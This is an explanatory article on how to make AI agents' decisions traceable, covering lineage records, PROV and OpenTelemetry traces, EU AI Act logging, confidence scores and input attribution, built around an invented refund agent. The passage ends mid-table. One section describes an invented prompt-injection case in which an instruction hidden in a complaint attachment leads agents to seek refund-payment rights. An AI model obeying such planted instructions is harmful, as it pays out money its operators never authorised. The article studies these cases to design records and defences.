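# Traceability by design for autonomous AI decisions: lineage records, confidence scores and the cost of oversight

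## What is a traceable decision, and why do people ask for one?

Traceability by design means building AI systems so that every decision leaves a record of the data, model, instructions and permissions behind it. Builders can also attach an estimate of how likely each decision is to be right. The approach draws on two older bodies of work. Scientists keep records of where their data came from so that others can repeat a computation, and scholars of government have long argued over what it takes to hold an official to account. Both matter more now that companies let AI systems make payments, delete data and send messages without a person approving each step.

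Such systems are called agents: AI systems that carry out a task over several steps by calling tools (other programs, such as a database or a payment service), and that can change things outside themselves. *No One to Blame* (2026), a paper on AI and unaccountability, contrasts agents with earlier classifiers and text generators, which worked as passive tools on narrow tasks. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for systems that also have lasting memory, plan ahead and correct themselves. The broader definition is enough for questions of traceability, because people will ask who is responsible even when a simple program moves money based on a model's output.

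### An agent that pays refunds

Take an invented online shop whose agent handles refund claims in five steps:

1. It reads the order.
2. It retrieves the shop's refund policy.
3. It queries the courier about the parcel.
4. It decides whether to refund.
5. If the decision is yes, it pays.

The sequence takes ten seconds and the shop handles 1,000 claims an hour, so about three claims are in progress at any moment. The agent takes up to 5,000 steps an hour, and nobody reads them as they happen.

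A customer reports that a parcel never arrived, and the courier's reply includes a signature for it. The shop's current policy rules out a refund when there is a signature, but the search in step 2 returned last year's policy, which had no such rule, so the agent refunds the customer. Three weeks later an accountant notices the mistake, and the shop asks for its money back.

The customer wants to know who approved the refund, why the shop has changed its decision and where to object. An engineer wants to know which versions of the policy and the model the agent used, and how many other claims it decided the same way. If the old policy stayed in the search index for an eight-hour shift, the agent decided 8,000 claims under it. A regulator asks who authorized the agent to pay, up to what amount, and which company is responsible for a wrong payment.

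One document is unlikely to satisfy everyone who asks for a traceable decision. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, observe that developers need the detailed sequence of steps and errors, auditors need the policy versions and permissions, and users need a clear account of what happened and what they can still change. A full record may expose sensitive data, while a summary may omit details a complainant needs. Shi and DiFranzo suggest separate views for different readers, all linked to one identifier for the action.

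The refund also illustrates some terms. A *decision* is a choice by an agent that leads to an action with consequences, as in step 4. A *run* is the whole sequence from request to outcome, which took ten seconds here. An *event* is one recorded step of a run, such as the query to the courier and its reply, and a *trace* is the stored events of one run, in order. A *lineage record* is a trace that links each decision to the data, model, instructions and permissions it came from. From a bare trace, the engineer may learn only that the agent retrieved a policy at 14:02:03 and paid at 14:02:10. The lineage record also links the payment to the specific version of the policy, the model and its instructions, and the permission that let the agent spend that much.

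A *confidence score* is a number that estimates the probability that a step or run is correct. Suppose the decision to refund had a score of 0.95. The score is useful only if about 95 in 100 decisions with that score turn out to be right, a property called *calibration*. Even then, the mistaken refund could be one of the other five. A model working from the wrong policy may have nothing in its input that would lower the score.

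*Oversight* is the checking of an agent's decisions by people or software that can stop, correct or reverse them. The accountant's check came three weeks late. If the payment had waited for a clerk's approval, the shop would have had a *check before action*, which differs from a record made during the run. Shi and DiFranzo write that a checkpoint after payment "records consent too late".

They also explain well why the demand for records has grown. An agent is useful because its user doesn't approve every step, but this means the user must later rely on whatever the surrounding software enforced and recorded. They call this the reduced-supervision paradox. The work of verifying has moved into permissions, traces and checkpoints that somebody had to build in advance.

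### Provenance, traceability and explanation

People use "traceability" to mean several different things, and the differences matter when a decision goes wrong. Provenance is where something came from. For example, this policy text came from a file that the shop's legal team published last year. Traceability is about how things connect. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026), a study of how organisations release AI software, quotes the international standard on software life cycles, which defines traceability roughly as how far one can establish relationships between things, especially between a thing and its successor. The shop would have provenance without traceability if it knew the full history of two policy files but couldn't tell which one the payment was based on.

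Azarang adds a further property, justifiability, which is whether the evidence available at the time warranted the step. Of the three properties, only justifiability can produce a refusal. Azarang is writing about software releases, but the same idea applies to the refund case, where a check would compare the courier's signature with the current policy and block the payment. A lineage record can hold everything this check needs, but it won't stop the payment because it only stores the facts and doesn't compare them.

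An explanation tells people why the model chose as it did. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) cites a helpful one, in which a classifier labels a creature a spider because it has eight legs instead of six. In the refund case, the explanation would be that the agent paid because the policy had no signature rule, and would have refused if there had been one. That may well be true, but the lineage record shows only that the old policy was part of the model's input. The model might have paid under the new policy too. If the explanation comes from the agent, the system that acted is also making the case for its action, a further problem that Shi and DiFranzo raise.

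How much this matters depends on who is asking. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) point out in *Decision Provenance* that holding someone accountable may or may not require looking inside the technology. The customer probably only needs to know that the shop used an outdated policy, while the engineer who has to prevent a repeat needs to know whether that policy affected the decision.

### What accountability requires

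Accountability is the hardest of these words to define. According to Kacianka and Pretschner, a survey by Maranke Wieringa found that writing on accountability for algorithms typically follows the definition in Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration writing about the institutions of the European Union, complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition. Under it, an actor must explain and justify what it did to a forum, which can ask questions and reach a verdict, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is whoever has the standing to demand the account, such as a superior, a court, an audit office or a parliament.

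Bovens splits the definition into seven conditions, all of which must hold. Set against the refund, they show how far a record reaches.

| Bovens' condition | In the refund case | What a lineage record supplies |
|---|---|---|
| An actor and a forum stand in a relationship | The shop and a consumer regulator | Names of the parties, if someone chose to log them |
| The actor has a duty to come forward | A law or contract makes the shop respond | Nothing |
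| It must explain and justify | The shop sets out why it paid and why that was proper | Material for the explanation; the justifying is left to the shop |
| The account covers its conduct | The payment, and also the choice to run an agent on an unchecked policy index | Good evidence of the payment, less of the choice |
| The forum can pose questions | The regulator asks why nobody removed the old policy | Answers only where someone foresaw the question when deciding what to log |
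| The forum can pass judgement | The regulator finds the shop careless, or doesn't | Evidence, but no standard of care |
| The actor may face consequences | A fine, an order, bad publicity | Nothing |

Scholars disagree about the last condition, and some would count reporting and debate as enough. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, though they need not follow in every case, because that possibility separates being held to account from providing information voluntarily. He uses "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries can't formally punish anyone but still get people redress. Transparency alone isn't accountability either. If the shop published every trace on its website, no particular body would have to read them, and the shop wouldn't have to answer to anyone.

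Records play a larger part in other definitions of accountability. Kacianka and Pretschner discuss Bovens alongside the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, whose definition includes a right to punish the actor for failing to inform or explain, and who treats punishment for the content of the decision as a separate matter. A shop that handed over a complete lineage record and a frank explanation would have met most of Lindberg's requirements even if the refund was wrong, but under Bovens' definition it would only have reached the start of the hearing.

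Sources also disagree about who the actor is. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies a similar definition to AI itself and finds that too often people can't question it, enter into a discussion with it or sanction it. Singh and colleagues hold that people and organisations are called to account, including for what machines under their control do. Their answer is the workable one for the refund, since a fine has no effect on a program. But the forum then has to find the right people, and there may be many: the shop, the supplier of the model, a contractor who maintains the policy search, the courier.

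Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and lists four ways to deal with it. A forum can hold the organisation liable as a whole, hold the person at the top responsible, pick any member to answer for all, or judge each person by their own contribution. A lineage record is most useful for judging individual contributions, because that requires working out who did what. A regulator that only wants to fine the shop as a company needs much less information.

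### Where the idea came from, and what its advocates claim

Singh, Cobbe and Norval linked provenance to accountability in 2018, before today's AI agents existed. They considered chains of connected systems with different owners. For example, a sensor feeds a model, the model's output goes into a database, and a second model uses the database to trigger an action. Each owner loses sight of the data once it leaves their system, so a faulty sensor can cause disruption far away with no visible link. They proposed decision provenance, which means recording each decision's inputs, its nature and its effects further down the chain, much as manufacturers track parts through a supply chain.

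Singh and colleagues expected provenance records to help engineers find the point of failure, companies show that they had met their legal duties, and investigators identify which organisation was liable. Users could see where their data would go before handing it over. The same records could also clear a company of blame, though the authors say that provenance won't solve every problem of accountability. They supported their argument with illustrations but did not test it in a trial.

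In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues proposed reviewability, a framework that, as Shi and DiFranzo describe it, treats an automated decision as a process involving people and machines, which begins before the decision and extends beyond it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that explanations of a model give a regulator too little information, and that organisations should work out which records to keep at every stage, including the human ones. In the refund case, those records would cover the meeting where someone agreed to let the agent pay without approval. Kroll's *Outlining Traceability*, also from 2021, presents traceability as the way to turn accountability from a goal into requirements that engineers can meet. Under those requirements, the records must establish how a system worked, and also how and for what purpose people created it.

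More recent proposals are closer to working software. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank then has to find out which version of the model was answering on that channel, what settings it ran with, and who approved the release or any emergency fix. In many organisations, they write, those facts lie scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. They claim that a single chronological record, joining technical changes to approvals, would let the bank reconstruct what changed, when, and on whose authority. (The EU's AI Act will require automatic logs for some systems.)

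*Right to History* (2026) goes further, claiming that records could let people who delegate work to agents prove to outsiders what happened and check that the agents stayed within their permissions. This requires records to be *tamper-evident*, meaning that later changes can be detected, though not necessarily prevented.

Hu and colleagues make the strongest claim, that explicit provenance is the only viable basis for computing responsibility and acting on it. They measure a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus the probability of the harm had someone neutralised that party's decisions and left everything else unchanged. If the wrong refund had a 90% chance with the contractor's stale index and 10% without it, the contractor's contribution is 0.8. They then divide responsibility in proportion to contribution among those who could reasonably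 have foreseen the harm. They acknowledge that nobody observes a party's contribution directly, so investigators would have to approximate it from traces, replays and controlled experiments.

The word "only" looks too strong for responsibility in general, because a regulator can hold the shop liable as a company without computing anyone's share. The claim is more plausible for dividing blame among the shop, the contractor and the model's supplier, since each can blame the others without some such record.

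Shi and DiFranzo are skeptical of the push for traceability because they worry that a company able to display detailed traces will look accountable while the people it has harmed still have nowhere to complain. Of the 63 public papers and documents on agents that they examined, 37 clearly described monitoring traces and one clearly described a way to contest what the agent had done.

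## What must the record of a decision contain?

### The legal minimum

The European Union's AI Act requires logs from high-risk AI systems, a category that includes AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such a system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. These records must help people notice when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially. They must also help the provider (the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name) monitor it after sale, and help the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor its operation.

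The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Their logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Companies with other kinds of system must work out what to log from the system's purpose and their own risk assessment, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide.

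Article 12 doesn't mention a confidence score, so a face-matching system could log every item the article lists without storing how close the match was. Articles 19 and 26, which cover how long companies keep the logs, don't require a score either, though a law for a particular industry or the standards still in draft might.

The Act doesn't require reasons in the log either. In *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI*, Sadalage and Chandrasekaran (2026) write that Article 12 exists so that a company can reconstruct why a system acted. But the wording of Article 12 covers only the traceability of the system's functioning, and they concede that the company itself has to make sure it can answer a regulator's questions from its logs.

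Providers must keep logs for at least six months under Article 19, and the European Commission's *Article 26* summary gives the same minimum for deployers. The provider's duty covers only logs under its own control, according to the wording in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran put the maximum fine for breaking the record-keeping rules at €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher. Six months would have been enough for the accountant who found the wrong refund after three weeks, but if a customer sued a year later, the log might already have been deleted.

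These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. For AI built into products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page. A shop's refund agent probably belongs to neither group, so the shop would keep its record by choice or because another law requires it.

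Two standards on AI logging may give companies more detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international technical standard. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to connect that technical work to the Act, so that a company following it could presume that it complies. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. The listing for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first duties begin.

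*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions won't satisfy Article 12 where people and AI share the work. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. The refund is an example. A perfect log of the agent's five steps would not show who at the shop was supposed to keep the policy index current.

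### Links between data, steps and people

Engineers can structure a record with PROV, a general vocabulary for describing where data came from. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for the web, issued it in 2013, so it predates AI agents. PROV has three basic classes. An *entity* is a piece of data, such as the policy file. An *activity* is something that happens, such as the decision step. An *agent* is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity, so the shop, a clerk and the refund program could all be agents in PROV's sense.

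Named relations connect them:

| PROV relation | Connects | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| used | Activity to entity | The decision step used last year's policy text |
| wasGeneratedBy | Entity to activity | The decision came out of the decision step |
| wasInformedBy | Activity to activity | The payment step relied on the decision step |
| wasAssociatedWith | Activity to agent | The refund program carried out the decision step |
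| wasAttributedTo | Entity to agent | The decision belongs to the refund program |
| wasDerivedFrom | Entity to entity | The passage in the search index came from the legal team's file |

These relations are the edges of a *provenance graph*, whose nodes are data, steps and actors. The edges point backwards in time, so an engineer can start at the payment and follow them to the decision, then to the policy text, then to the file that text came from.

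PROV has no terms for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It treats each tool use and each model call as an activity. A model call uses a prompt and a model, whose entry holds its name, provider and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the output varies. The call generates a response, which the graph attributes to the AI agent. The graph also links each tool use to the model calls that informed it. Ordinary data processing is recorded in the same graph, so an investigator can trace a bad model output into steps that did not involve AI.

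Souza and colleagues use the example of a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Sensors collect data as the printer lays down each layer. A physics model on a supercomputer then predicts the results of different choices for the coming layers, and a separate routine scores them. An AI agent sends the scores to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which picks an option. Each choice influences the next, and a print can have thousands of layers, so one mistake near the bottom can affect everything above it.

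Souza and colleagues describe five queries that a researcher could run on this graph:

1. Trace a decision back through the scores, the physics model and the previous decision to the original sensor data.
2. Find what the agent decided at layer 2, which options it had, and what the model gave as its reasoning.
3. Retrieve the exact prompt and response behind a surprising decision.
4. Follow one decision forward to the later ones it fed into.
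5. Trace a faulty decision back to the bad data, then forward to everything else that data affected.

The shop's engineer needs the fifth query, which would trace the mistaken refund back to last year's policy text and then forward to every decision that used it, giving the list of 8,000 claims. This works only if all 8,000 runs point to the same node for the policy. If each run stored its own unlabelled copy, the engineer would have 8,000 unconnected graphs.

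The demonstration was small, and its queries ran on a workflow that imitated the real one because the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. The software recorded only the agent's ID and name, although the model has room for the versions of the agent's tools and configuration. Souza and colleagues showed that these queries are possible but didn't measure how often they give a complete answer. A separate problem is that a "used" link may not mark a cause.

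### Timed steps

Engineers also trace requests through software to find faults and delays, often with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting trace data. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* that an OpenTelemetry trace covers a whole execution and consists of spans. Each span is one operation, with attributes that describe it. The refund's trace would have one span for the whole run and five more inside it. Programs pass the trace's identifier along with each request, so a courier query is recorded under the correct run even when three claims are in progress at once.

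OpenTelemetry also has conventions for naming the attributes of generative AI, so that tools from different vendors can read the same trace. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) lists the main attributes: the provider, the type of operation, the model requested, the model that responded, and the number of input and output tokens (the word fragments models read and write). Recording both models is useful because a customer may request one by a general name and get a specific version. The conventions now extend to agents, workflows and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools. Their overall status is still "Development", so anyone building on them should expect changes.

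Seyedghorban and colleagues built a tracing tool on OpenTelemetry with extra fields for agents. For each tool call, it stores the tool's name, an identifier for the call and, optionally, a short preview and a digest of the arguments. A digest is a short string computed from the content, which lets someone check whether two texts match without storing either in full. An investigator can't recover a prompt from its digest, so they also need a copy of the prompt from another source.

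Nested spans are good evidence of when each step happened but weaker evidence that the decision used the policy passage, because they have no relation like PROV's "used" to link the two. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on agent records, lists several things that ordinary traces don't fully capture, including retrieved passages, items in memory, the reasons given for tool calls, and changes outside the system. Engineers can store these as extra attributes, but then each company chooses its own names for them.

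Some researchers want the record to include reasoning too. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) claims that OpenTelemetry, PROV-AGENT and audit trails weren't designed to capture reasoning, and that nobody can in general reconstruct it faithfully from a system's saved states. This is a good argument for saving the model's stated reasons at the time of the decision. Those reasons may be false, so a careful record would label them as text the model wrote.

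In Sadalage and Chandrasekaran's example of a trace, a bank's agent approves a $2.4 million trade-finance transaction in about 30 seconds. Three spans of the trace hold the customer's identity check, the sanctions check and the credit terms, and the last span holds the approval with "a 94% confidence score" and the chain of reasoning. Elsewhere they describe combining data-quality signals and a model's own confidence into a single score as an open design problem. A regulator would therefore need to know what went into the 94%, so the record needs at least one more field.

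A company can follow both PROV and OpenTelemetry and still keep a bad record, such as a trace that lacks the version of the policy. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) explains that the standards define what to capture and how to format it, but don't ensure that someone can later reconstruct a decision from the result.

### From source data to effect

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) specifies the minimum fields needed to answer an investigator's questions, such as who approved an action and what it changed. Its record has eight stages, beginning with source data, retrieval and the model's inference. The fields for these stages include the dataset's version, the consent or other basis for using it, the ranking of the retrieved passages and the prompt's version.

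Recommendation and decision are separate stages. A model may recommend a refund that a clerk then adopts, and the record should state who adopted it, any power to override it, and the result of any check. The action stage lists the tool, the permission, the value, and whether the action is reversible. The next stage describes the effect, including the change to outside records and any rollback. The last stage, feedback, covers the outcome, anything the agent wrote to its memory, and any use of the case in retraining.

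This adds much that a lawyer would want and that an OpenTelemetry trace lacks. One example is reversibility, which can't be determined from timing data. Darapaneni and colleagues judge it by an action's effects in the world rather than in the database. A company can reverse a refund in its accounts, for example, but the customer has still received it. They therefore want the organisation to classify its actions by reversibility in advance and keep the classifications in a versioned table.

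Darapaneni and colleagues add an entry to the record when one agent hands work to another. In their invented example, an Indian revenue office uses agents to handle complaints, and an attachment to one complaint contains an instruction to issue a refund of 5,000 rupees. An agent's summary of the attachment makes the instruction look as if it came from the official in charge. The next agent then requests a refund tool, and the right to pay up to 5,000 rupees, on behalf of the agent that carries out actions. The handoff entry lists the rights requested, the narrower rights granted (to update the complaint's status but not to pay) and the source of the instruction, marked "retrieved_content".

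That last field would help the shop, since a customer could hide an instruction in a claim. Neither MCP nor A2A, a protocol for connecting agents to each other, carries it. A company that wants to know where an instruction came from after two summaries has to attach that information itself and make sure both summaries include it.

The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose covers more of what happens before a run. It records three kinds of human decision as separate events. An *approval* gives permission, for example to deploy a model. A *waiver* excuses a project from a normal control for a limited time or purpose. An *attestation* formally states that something is the case, for example that an evaluation was complete. Each has an owner, a rationale, a scope and references to supporting documents. Managers can enter them with a command-line tool, without changing the agent's code.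 Industries could add their own rules, for instance that no deployment may count as complete without an approval whose scope covers it.

In the refund case, this would preserve the decision to let the agent pay without a clerk, which probably matters more to a regulator than anything that happened at 14:02. The schema fits single runs less well, because its common fields identify the event, time, actor, model, dataset and deployment, but not the run. If three refunds were in progress at once, their events would be mixed in one chronological list, and an engineer would need to put a run identifier in the free-form "details" field to separate them.

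*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) suggests a smaller package for auditors: a summary of the agent's plan, the inputs and outputs of its tools, and hashes of the evidence. The shop could draw this package from the full record, but keeping only the package would be risky, because the engineer looking for other affected claims needs details that nobody knew were important when the run ended.

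### Where to capture events

A record can contain only what a program intercepted or a person entered. Programs usually intercept events from inside the agent's own code. With the software of Souza and colleagues, a developer adds one line above a tool's function, and the software stores the inputs and outputs each time the function runs. A wrapper around the model likewise stores prompts, responses and settings. Ojewale and colleagues attach their code to training software and to the web server that receives requests.

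Wrappers capture meaning well because the program still has the policy text and the prompt in readable form when they run. But developers have to remember to add them. If someone adds a second payment function without a wrapper, refunds made through it won't appear in the trace.

A company can also send every tool call through a gateway, a program that checks permissions before passing the call on. Darapaneni and colleagues put their enforcement point at the tool call. A log kept there can include the calls the gateway refused and the permission behind each call it allowed. It won't include the prompt or the retrieved passages unless they also go through the gateway. It is also reliable only if each tool matches its description, since an MCP server can describe one tool and implement another. If the payment service replies "accepted", the gateway can log the reply but can't verify whether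 the money arrived.

The operating system handles the files an agent's program opens, the processes it starts and the network connections it makes, so it can record them even if no developer added a wrapper. Computer scientists have long studied provenance at this level. *ExecWeave* (2026), a paper on tracing agents across several layers of software, cites work from 2006 on storage systems that keep provenance. But these records are hard to interpret, because much of the refund appears in them only as a series of encrypted connections. An investigator could tell that the program contacted the payment service at 14:02:10, but not how much it paid or why. The shop's operating system also can't record what happens inside the supplier's model or the courier's database, which run on other companies' machines.

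The shop would do best to use both wrappers and a gateway, with a shared run identifier. If the gateway then logged a payment that had no matching wrapper event, the engineer could trace it to the function someone forgot to wrap.

### The record of one refund

Here is a complete record for the mistaken refund, with invented values. Digests are cut to four characters.

| Field | Content | Captured by |
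|---|---|---|
| Run | Run 7F31, claim 55102; 14 September 2026, 14:02:00 to 14:02:10 | Wrapper |
| Parties | Shop, model supplier, search contractor, courier, payment service | Staff, at set-up |
| Request | Customer's message that the parcel never arrived; text held separately, digest 90be | Wrapper |
| Program | Refund agent, source code version 91c4 | Wrapper |
| Model | Requested "supplier-large"; supplier returned "supplier-large-0820"; temperature 0.7 | Wrapper |
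| Instructions | Refund prompt v14, digest a81f | Wrapper |
| Tools | Tool definitions v6, digest 3c07 | Gateway |
| Search | Settings v9, digest 77d0; index rebuilt that day at 09:00 | Wrapper |
| Order | Order 88310, €48, read at 14:02:01 | Wrapper |
| Policy | "refund-policy-current", passage 3, ranked first at 14:02:03; digest e5d2; valid 1 January to 31 December 2025 | Wrapper |
| Courier's reply | Delivered, signature on file; 14:02:05, digest 18aa | Gateway |
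| Decision | Refund in full, 14:02:08; the other options were to refuse or to ask a clerk | Wrapper |
| Stated reason | "No rule excludes signed deliveries" (text written by the model) | Wrapper |
| Confidence score | 0.95 | Wrapper |
| Method of scoring | 19 of 20 parallel answers to the same input chose "refund"; scoring program v3; last calibration check 1 September 2026 | Wrapper |
| Permission | Refunds up to €100 | Gateway |
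| Approval | Head of customer service, 3 March 2026, for refund prompt v12 | Manager |
| Waiver | No check before action under €100 until 31 December 2026; reason given: too few clerks | Manager |
| Action | €48 to the original card, 14:02:10; reversible only if the customer pays it back | Gateway |
| Effect | Payment service accepted, reference PX-20417 | Gateway |
| Later entry | 5 October 2026: refund was wrong, signature rule applied | Accountant |

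The engineer can find the problem in the policy row, where the validity period ended more than eight months before the refund. Comparing the dates would have caught it before payment. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran recommend rejecting a search index that the system hasn't successfully rebuilt within a set period, such as 24 hours. That test catches a stalled update, but it would have missed this problem because the index was five hours old and contained the wrong file.

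The 0.95 score measured agreement among 20 answers that all relied on the same retrieved policy, so a high score did not mean the policy was current. Without the scoring method's row in the record, the accountant might read 0.95 as a 95% chance that the shop owed the money.

A regulator might be more interested in the approval, which was for version 12 of the prompt when the agent was running version 14. Azarang's conditions for a justified release include an authorisation that covers what the organisation deployed and comes in the right order relative to the evidence. Versions 13 and 14 may have fixed only spelling mistakes, which the regulator can check by comparing all three versions if the shop kept them.

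### Why a version label can drift

This record identifies the prompt by a label, v14, and a digest. The shop assigns the label, and someone with access can later attach it to different text. The digest is calculated from the text with a standard function such as SHA-256, so changing a single comma produces a different digest. Anyone who has the text can repeat the calculation and check whether the result matches the recorded digest.

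In the policy row, the label "refund-policy-current" appeared in the log both before and after the wrong file entered the index. An accountant who had only the label would conclude that the agent used the current policy, but digest e5d2 wouldn't match the legal team's file for 2026. To find out what the agent did read, the shop would also have to keep the old file, because a digest doesn't contain the text.

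Azarang's survey from August 2026 suggests that platforms rarely provide such a digest for a whole agent. It covered the documentation of 47 platforms, 20 for building and releasing software and 27 for running models and agents. Azarang checked whether each platform recorded a digest of the full behavioural configuration (the model version, instructions, tool definitions, and retrieval and runtime settings). The survey also covered digests of the software or model file, approvals with a name and time, and provenance records.

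Each of the 188 cells got one of three grades: "default" if the platform makes the record in normal operation, "opt-in" if the customer has to switch on a separate feature, and "absent" if the relevant documentation describes no such record. Every cell was then graded a second time without reference to the first grade. Azarang also kept a hash of each page and the date it was retrieved, so anyone repeating the survey can tell whether a page has changed.

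| Recorded by default | Software-release platforms (20) | Model and agent platforms (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the software or model file | 5 | 7 |
| Approval, with name and time | 13 | 8 |
| Provenance | 0 | 11 |
| Digest of the full configuration | 0 | 0 |

By default, 16 of the 27 model and agent platforms use a version label to identify all or most of the configuration. The provider promises not to alter version 14, but a name such as "production" can point to version 14 today and version 15 tomorrow. Even a fixed version may depend on things that can change. On Google's Vertex AI, an agent version can hold the storage addresses of files instead of their contents. On Vercel, a team can change its routing rules to send requests to a different model without changing the deployment's identity.

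Labels also go wrong in practice. Azarang cites a study of the largest public model registry, in which about 41% of changes to model weights appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation. In the organisation whose problems prompted the survey, the digests in one file were all correct, but the release label had been wrong for twelve releases in a row.

Some platforms come close to providing a full digest. Ollama, a program for running models locally, computes a digest of the model's weights, template, system prompt and parameters, but not of the serving settings. Hugging Face identifies the contents of a model repository by digest, but its hosted endpoints use the latest version unless the customer pins an earlier one.

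The zero for the configuration digest is probably reliable as a finding about documentation. The two grading rounds agreed on 43 of the 47 cells for the digest, and they never both graded it as a default. Agreement was lower elsewhere, at 78 of 108 cells across the model and agent platforms. Anthropic's Claude graded both rounds, so they could share mistakes that comparing them wouldn't expose, and a single author settled the disagreements. Platforms may also deliver less than their documentation describes, so 16 is an upper limit.

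The count may already be out of date. OpenAI had scheduled its stored prompts and agent builder to shut down on 30 November 2026. Customers would then have to keep versions in their own repositories. Anthropic, meanwhile, was introducing versioning for whole agents. Azarang plans to repeat the survey by February 2027.

The shop can compute digests itself for everything it holds: the code, the prompt, the tool definitions, the search settings and the policy text. It should leave out anything meant to differ between testing and live use, such as the server name, or the digests will never match. Azarang recommends deciding in advance which parts must stay the same. A shop with a fixed model, instructions stored with the code, unchanging tools and no live search could use a digest of its source code alone.

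The supplier's model is harder to verify because the shop never holds the file. *Silent Updates*, a study that Azarang cites, examined nine companies that offer their own models and seven that host models for others. None published information that would let an outsider verify that the model answering requests was the one in the documentation. The name "supplier-large-0820" in the refund record is therefore the supplier's label, and the shop has no digest to check it against.

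## Does the record show which data caused the decision?

The record of run 7F31 shows that the model's input contained last year's refund policy, the order, the courier's reply and the customer's message. It doesn't show which of these caused the decision. Suppose the message ended, "I've shopped with you for nine years and never complained," and the engineer notices the outdated policy, puts the right file in the search index and closes the case. If the loyalty sentence led the model to pay, the shop will keep paying similar claims under the correct policy.

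The software around the model can record all of the model's inputs and outputs, but even a complete record won't show which data caused a decision. The model processes its whole input together, and nothing in the output reliably shows which parts affected the decision.

### Influence and support

*From Agent Traces to Trust*, the 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, distinguishes two ways data can relate to a decision. Data *influences* a decision if the agent would have acted differently without the data, and *supports* a decision if the data's content is a good enough reason for the decision.

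To find out whether data influenced a decision, someone has to remove or change the data and run the step again. A reader who knows nothing about the run can check for support by judging whether the data justifies the decision, using a threshold set in advance. The shop's current policy supports refusing the refund in run 7F31, although the agent never received that policy.

The loyalty sentence may have influenced the model's decision to pay, but it doesn't support that decision, because neither version of the policy mentions loyalty. Wang and colleagues also discuss a false item in an agent's memory that triggers an action. Once the error is discovered, they want the record to show both that the item caused the action and that it was false.

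They represent a run as a provenance graph with nine kinds of edge, some of them borrowed from PROV. A *use* edge means only that the software supplied the data to a step. A *depend-on* edge means the step would have gone differently without the data, and a *trigger* edge means the step wouldn't have happened at all. Other edges compare contents (*support*, *contradict*, *invalidate*) or mark one text as a reworking of another (*derive*). Each edge also has an origin: the software logged it, someone inferred it afterwards, or the agent declared it. A program can log *use* edges as the agent runs, but *depend-on* edges always have to be inferred, so a graph built only from logs has none.

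Wang and colleagues compute a smaller graph, or projection, from this one for readers who want to know what evidence backs a claim. The projection keeps the edges that record comparison or derivation of content and discards those for use, generation, dependence, triggering and updating. It adds an edge marked as a candidate where content could have flowed from data to a claim through the discarded steps and nobody has judged whether the data supports the claim. In their worked example, an agent answers a question from a retrieved passage and a memory item that later proves wrong. The projection keeps 7 of the 20 edges and adds 4 candidates, one of which shows that the discredited memory may have reached the answer.

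In the refund case, if the engineer ran a test and found that the loyalty sentence had changed the decision, the finding would be a "depend-on" edge, which the projection deletes. The customer's message would remain only as a candidate, like any input that nobody had assessed. The projection also drops the actor's identity and the scope of its permissions, and runs that made different tool calls in a different order can look the same. A regulator could reasonably start from this view, but the shop needs to keep the full graph.

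### Removing an input and running the decision again

The most direct test of influence is *leave-one-out*: remove one piece of the input, run the model again and compare. If the engineer can see the probabilities that the model assigns to words, one run per piece is enough. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the score for piece i as:

score(i) = log p(output | full context, request) − log p(output | context without piece i, request)

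A large positive score means that removing the piece made the recorded output much less likely. Scoring n pieces takes n runs, which requires a lot of computation for long inputs, as Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*.

Without those probabilities, the engineer has to count outcomes, and each removal needs many runs because the model doesn't always give the same answer. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't fully solve this. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains that hosted models still vary because rounding errors depend on how the supplier groups requests. Shah's software lets an engineer replace a tool's reply or edit the history at any step. It then runs the agent forward several times from that step and reports the change in outcomes with confidence intervals. It also reports how often a replay with no changes reproduces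 the recorded action.

The record of run 7F31 already supplies a baseline, since 19 of 20 parallel answers chose "refund". Suppose the engineer reruns the decision step with changes and gets these results (the numbers are invented):

| Input to the decision step | Reruns that refund |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 95% |
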